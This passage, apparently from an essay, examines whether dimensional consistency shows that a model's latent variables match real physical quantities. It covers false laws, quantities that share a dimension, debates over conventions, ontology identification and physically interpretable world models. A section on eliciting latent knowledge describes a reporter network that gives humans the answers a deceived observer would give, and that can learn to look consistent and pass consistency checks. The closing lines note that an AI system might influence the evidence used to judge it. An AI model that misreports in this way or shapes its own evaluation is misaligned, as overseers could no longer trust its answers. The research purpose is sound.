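- Therefore, this model's variables are real physical quantities.

Passing a dimensional check doesn't show that a model's ontology matches the world. A false law can be dimensionally consistent, and so can a true law about a different quantity or a theory about things that don't exist.

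### A false law that passes

Lange (2009), in *Dimensional Explanations*, imagines a world in which gravity is proportional to the squares of both masses:

F = G₂M²m²/r²,

where M is the star's mass, m the planet's mass and r the distance between them. This law is dimensionally consistent if the constant G₂ has dimension L³M⁻³T⁻². Setting the force equal to the planet's mass times its acceleration gives the period T of a circular orbit:

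T² = 4π²r³/(G₂M²m).

The period still grows as r^(3/2), as it does for real planets, so a model that had learned this law would pass the Kepler scaling test proposed in the section on orbits, which enlarges the orbit without changing the masses. To expose the error, a tester would have to compare planets of different masses at the same distance. Under the false law, a planet four times as heavy has half the period, whereas real planets have almost exactly the same period because they are so much lighter than their star.

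Even a coincidence can pass a dimensional check. When Lange wrote the paper, Lange's son weighed as many pounds as Lange was years old. Dividing the weight by one pound and the age by one year gives a relation that holds in any units. Bridgman did the same with the tide formula. Lange concludes that we need no deep principle to explain why the laws of physics hold in any units.

### The right dimension for the wrong thing

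A latent variable that scales as an energy could be a torque. If someone turns a bolt through one radian with a constant torque of 10 newton metres, they do 10 joules of work. The two numbers are equal in any consistent system of units because a radian is dimensionless. After two radians, the torque is still 10 newton metres, but the work has reached 20 joules.

*In Defence of Dimensions* (Jacobs, 2024) gives heat capacity and entropy as another pair of quantities with the same dimensions. Warming a kilogram of water from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius hardly changes its heat capacity, which is about 4,200 joules per kelvin, but raises its entropy by about 780 joules per kelvin. In both examples, a physical change can affect the two quantities differently, while a change of units always rescales them by the same factor.

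A theory can also be dimensionally sound and wrong about what exists. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was caloric, a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Rayleigh's analysis of a warm body in a cooler stream, described earlier, treats heat and temperature as independent dimensions and gives

rate of heat loss = κaθ f(avc/κ),

where a is the body's size, θ the temperature difference, v the speed of the stream, κ the liquid's thermal conductivity and c its heat capacity per unit volume. Lange defends this treatment against Riabouchinsky's objection. No heat turns into work in this problem, or work into heat, so the formula would hold even if heat were a fluid.

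A model with caloric in its ontology could therefore predict the heat loss correctly and pass every test that rescales the units of heat, temperature, length and time. Its predictions would fail where motion produces heat. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt drill kept producing heat as long as the drill turned, which is hard to explain if the metal contains a fixed amount of fluid.

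### How much a result should change a tester's mind

Passing a dimensional check can be evidence that a variable represents a real quantity, even though it doesn't prove it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often variables pass when they represent a real quantity and how often they pass when they don't.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of the variables that represent a real quantity pass a dimensional check, and 30 percent of the others do. If a tester initially thinks a variable is as likely to represent a real quantity as not, a pass raises the probability that it does from 50 to 75 percent, and a failure lowers it to 12.5 percent, so a failure is the stronger evidence here. If the designers have built units equivariance into the model, every variable passes and the probability stays at 50 percent.

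The force of a failure depends on how rarely real quantities fail. If 40 percent of them fail because the network stores them in an awkward form, a failure lowers the probability only to about 36 percent. A tester who wants to draw a strong conclusion from a failure must therefore rule out other explanations:

| Other explanation for the failure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The rescaled inputs lie outside the training range | Use smaller factors, or train on a wider range |
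| The weights contain a fixed constant, such as Earth's gravity | See whether the error is the same factor for every input |
| The variable mixes several quantities | Fit several latent variables together |
| The variable stores a logarithm or another distorted version | Look for a constant shift, or fit a curve between the variable and the quantity |
| The tester forgot to rescale something | Put the true simulator through the same test |
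| The model's answers vary from run to run | Repeat the original input |
| The tester treated two related dimensions as independent | Change their units together |
| The training data obeyed several laws at once | Test a situation in which the laws come apart |

Lange gives an example of the last problem. For a body that starts from rest with constant acceleration a, the speed v and distance s after time t satisfy

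v² − 2as = v − at.

This equation, like Bridgman's sum of a speed and a distance, holds in any units but fails a formula check. A model that had learned it would make errors for a body already moving at the start.

Some of these explanations are consistent with a full match between the model's ontology and the world, while others limit the match. A network that stores the logarithm of a length still represents length. A network with the value of Earth's gravity fixed in its weights may represent height and time correctly, but it has no variable for gravity. If none of the explanations applies, the tester has good evidence that this variable is not a physical quantity, though the model could still represent the quantity being tested for somewhere else.

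### Whether dimensions are conventions

The test also assumes that a quantity has a particular dimension. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether this is a fact about the quantity or a choice by the people who measure it. Jalloh (2024), in *Metaphysics and Convention in Dimensional Analysis, 1914–1917*, traces the dispute to Richard Tolman and Percy Bridgman. Tolman thought that some dimensions are fundamental and all others derive from them, while Bridgman thought that people choose the base dimensions by convention.

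Jacobs rejects the view that dimensions are a matter of convention, but describes three kinds of freedom that support it. We can choose different base dimensions, for example by making speed basic and defining length as speed multiplied by time. We can remove a dimension by measuring distance as the time light takes to cover it, which makes speed dimensionless. Or we can add a dimension for speed and put a new constant into the equation that relates speed to distance and time. All these systems give the same predictions, so no experiment can distinguish between them.

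Whether length and time count as separate dimensions can change the result of a dimensional check. Suppose a latent variable adds a distance in light-seconds to a duration in seconds, so that a body 3 light-seconds away after 2 seconds gives the value 5. If the tester always changes the two units together, converting to light-minutes and minutes divides both terms by 60, and the variable passes. If the tester changes the unit of length alone, the variable fails because only one term is rescaled. A strict conventionalist holds that neither system of dimensions is the true one, so the tester can only report which system the check used.

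Jacobs argues that some systems of dimensions describe reality better because they explain more. For example, a weight of mass m hanging from a spring of stiffness k under gravity g bobs up and down with period P. With mass, length and time as separate dimensions, the only dimensionless group is kP²/m. The period must therefore be a pure number times √(m/k), and gravity cannot affect it. If we gave mass the same dimension as length, gP²/m would be a second dimensionless group, and dimensional analysis could no longer exclude gravity.

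Jacobs therefore recommends the system of dimensions that leaves the fewest dimensionless groups and, if several systems tie, the one with the fewest dimensions. In ordinary mechanics, where the speed of light plays no part, this favours separate dimensions for length and time, so it counts against a variable that mixing the two makes it fail the check. In a problem about light signals, the speed of light is already one of the quantities. Separate dimensions then leave no fewer groups, so a variable that adds distance to duration could be legitimate.

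This argument depends on treating dimensional analysis as an explanation and not only as a shortcut. Jacobs takes that claim from Lange, who does not defend realism about dimensions. Lange argues that a dimensional derivation can show which features of the fundamental laws matter. In the false gravity law example, the r^(3/2) in the period depends only on the length and time dimensions of the gravitational constant, so the wrong powers of mass leave it unchanged.

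Realists also disagree about what we can learn from dimensions. Jacobs mentions a view that Bradford Skow calls Construction, on which the values of a speed are built out of distances and durations. If that were right, finding that a latent variable scales as length over time would tell us something about what the variable is made of. Skow doubts the view because it seems to require that the units of the basic quantities determine the units of all the others. Jacobs makes the weaker claim that dimensions show how quantities relate to one another but not their inner nature. On that account, even a perfect result on a dimensional check would identify a variable only by its relations to other quantities.

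Jalloh argues that, in the original dispute, Tolman's view assigns the world more dimensional structure than physics needs, while Bridgman's has trouble explaining why dimensional analysis works. Jalloh proposes that the objective part of a dimension concerns what would happen if quantities were different. This view favours active rescaling over a change of units, because only active rescaling changes the quantities themselves.

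### What happens if every mass doubles

*The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries* (Jalloh, 2023) examines whether anyone would notice if every mass in the universe doubled overnight. Some philosophers have argued that nobody would, because the ratios between masses would stay the same, and that only these ratios are fundamental.

Doubling the masses can change whether a rocket escapes a planet. The escape speed is √(2GM/R), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. For Earth this is 11.2 kilometres per second. Doubling the mass raises it to 15.8, so a rocket launched at 12 kilometres per second would escape before the doubling but fall back after it. If G also halves, GM stays the same and the rocket escapes again. Jalloh uses the Buckingham Pi theorem to generalise this, arguing that two systems are empirically indistinguishable if all their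 dimensionless groups agree. Keeping those groups the same requires changing the constants along with the other quantities.

Jalloh's argument depends on whether G could have had a different value, which is a question about the laws of nature. A tester can halve G in a simulator, but nobody can prepare a real system in which G is halved. Testing a model of the real world therefore has to rely on cases that nature or an experiment provides.

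Jalloh's result also supports the earlier point that a model may need to store only dimensionless groups. A tester who required a latent variable that scales as a mass or a length would wrongly reject such a model.

### Finding what people care about in a model

AI safety researchers study a broader version of the matching problem, which they call ontology identification. The task is to find the things people care about in a model's own representation of the world. The task matters because a goal that people define in one set of terms may no longer be well defined if the AI system comes to represent the world in another, as de Blanc points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

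One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum description that contains no clearly defined atoms, it needs a new way to work out the temperature. Temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant has the dimensions of energy, so a tester could narrow the search to variables that scale as energies. But this search would also return energies that have nothing to do with temperature.

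De Blanc's proposed method looks for maps in both directions between two models' states that let either model simulate the other, and it doesn't use dimensions. To test the maps, a program translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the first model's prediction. It also compares what the two models predict the agent would see.

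In a small test, an agent whose goal was to stand at the right end of a corridor believed that the corridor had four positions, then learned that it had five. The best maps found in ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors, so the goal carried over correctly. They divided the middle position of the longer corridor about equally between the two middle positions of the shorter one. The positions are only labels for states and have no length, so the match came entirely from what the agent could do and see. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

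### Consistent answers from a bad reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what a camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

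The reporter could learn either to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond or to work out what a human watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers as long as the human is right. They differ if a robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, because the human would still believe it was there.

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising reporters whose answers to different inputs are inconsistent. A dimensional check would be a simple version of this. The tester could ask for the diamond's mass in both grams and kilograms, or describe the room in both feet and metres. But a reporter that imitates a competent human would pass. After the diamond was stolen, it would answer "2 grams" or "0.002 kilograms", which are consistent but both wrong. They raise the same objection to consistency penalties in general, since a bad reporter can learn to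 look consistent.

Most of the questions people care about do not have answers with units. Whether the diamond is in the room is a yes-or-no question, and the number of people in the room is a pure number. These answers should stay the same when the units change, but a model that counts chairs instead of people would also pass that test, as would a reporter that always answers "yes". Honesty, consent and ownership have no units either. Jacobs lists happiness among the quantities found in the world, along with mass and blood pressure, but happiness has no agreed unit.

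Dimensional checks would be most useful if an AI system's ontology differed from ours mainly in its physics, for example by describing atoms where people describe solid objects. Christiano and colleagues think such a deep mismatch is unlikely. They worry more about messy differences, in which some of a model's internal concepts have no short explanation in human terms.

### A stricter definition of a match

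For physical systems, researchers have a more demanding standard than dimensional consistency. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, require a map v from a model's latent state z to the physical variables that describe the system, such as positions and velocities. The map must satisfy

v(model's next state from z) = true next state from v(z).

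Mapping the model's latent state to physical variables and then applying the real laws must give the same result as letting the model predict the next latent state and then mapping that. The map must also give the system's actual state, because a map that sent every latent state to a pendulum hanging at rest would meet the first requirement alone, since a pendulum at rest stays at rest.

This definition allows a model to mix quantities in its latent variables, since v can separate them. It neither implies dimensional consistency nor follows from it. A model trained on balls falling on Earth could meet the definition exactly there and still fail when the tester changes the units, because the value of g is fixed in its weights. A model that gave a pendulum's period for small swings as 3√(ℓ/g) would be dimensionally consistent but fail the definition, because the factor should be 2π.

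Peper and colleagues surveyed existing world models and found none that were fully interpretable in this sense. They recommend four ways to get closer:

- Give separate parts of the latent state separate jobs. In a driving model, one part could describe the car's own motion, another its relation to other vehicles and a third the remaining scenery.
- Train each part to respond to the right changes. A brighter image should not alter the variables for position and speed.
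- Use whatever labels are available, from exact measurements to rough statements such as "the position is between a and b".
- Divide the predicted output into parts that people can check separately.

In small experiments on two benchmarks, Peper and colleagues found each of the four useful. Unlike a dimensional check, labels specify both which quantity the model should represent and which unit it should use, as when a position is labelled in metres. But the designers then impose part of the match between model and world, so a tester needs new measurements to see whether it holds beyond the labelled data.

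### What to test besides dimensions

A tester can intervene on a latent variable by changing its value inside the network and observing how the predictions change. If the variable acts as an object's mass, doubling it should halve the predicted acceleration from a given push. Passing this test is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because a probe can recover a quantity that the model does not use, or uses incorrectly, in its predictions, as happened with drag in PokeWorld.

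Interventions can also separate quantities with the same dimension. Suppose a variable in a model of a spinning wheel could represent either the wheel's kinetic energy or the torque on it. Doubling the variable should immediately make the wheel spin 1.41 times as fast if it represents energy, but if it represents torque, doubling it should not change the current speed, only double the rate at which the speed changes.

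The same method works for inertial and gravitational mass, which agree in every known experiment. Inertial mass is a body's resistance to acceleration, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. If a latent variable serves as both, doubling it should leave the body's predicted acceleration in a vacuum fall unchanged. If it serves only as inertial mass, doubling it should halve that acceleration.

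An intervention can mislead if it creates a state that never occurs in training. For example, if a network stores mass in two places, changing only one would make the two contradict each other. The tester could learn which latent variables to change together by changing the object itself and recording how all of them respond.

Predictions in a new regime are most useful where rival ontologies predict different results, as the caloric and molecular-motion theories of heat do for friction. A tester therefore has to think of at least one plausible alternative ontology before choosing the experiment.

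A tester can connect a latent variable to a particular quantity by comparing it with an independent measurement. Suppose three objects have measured masses of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms. If the variable's values for them are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5, it is proportional to mass, with 0.3 of the network's own units per kilogram. If the values are 0.30, 0.42 and 0.67, it is proportional to the square root of mass. Three objects could fit either pattern by chance, so a real test would need many more, including some whose mass does not simply follow their size.

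The measurement must not depend on the same evidence as the model's answer. In the diamond example, a second person watching the same video would not help, but a scale under the display case would reveal the theft unless the robber had tampered with it too. No such instrument exists for honesty or consent, so people would have to judge a model's answers about them from other evidence, some of which the AI system might be able to influence.
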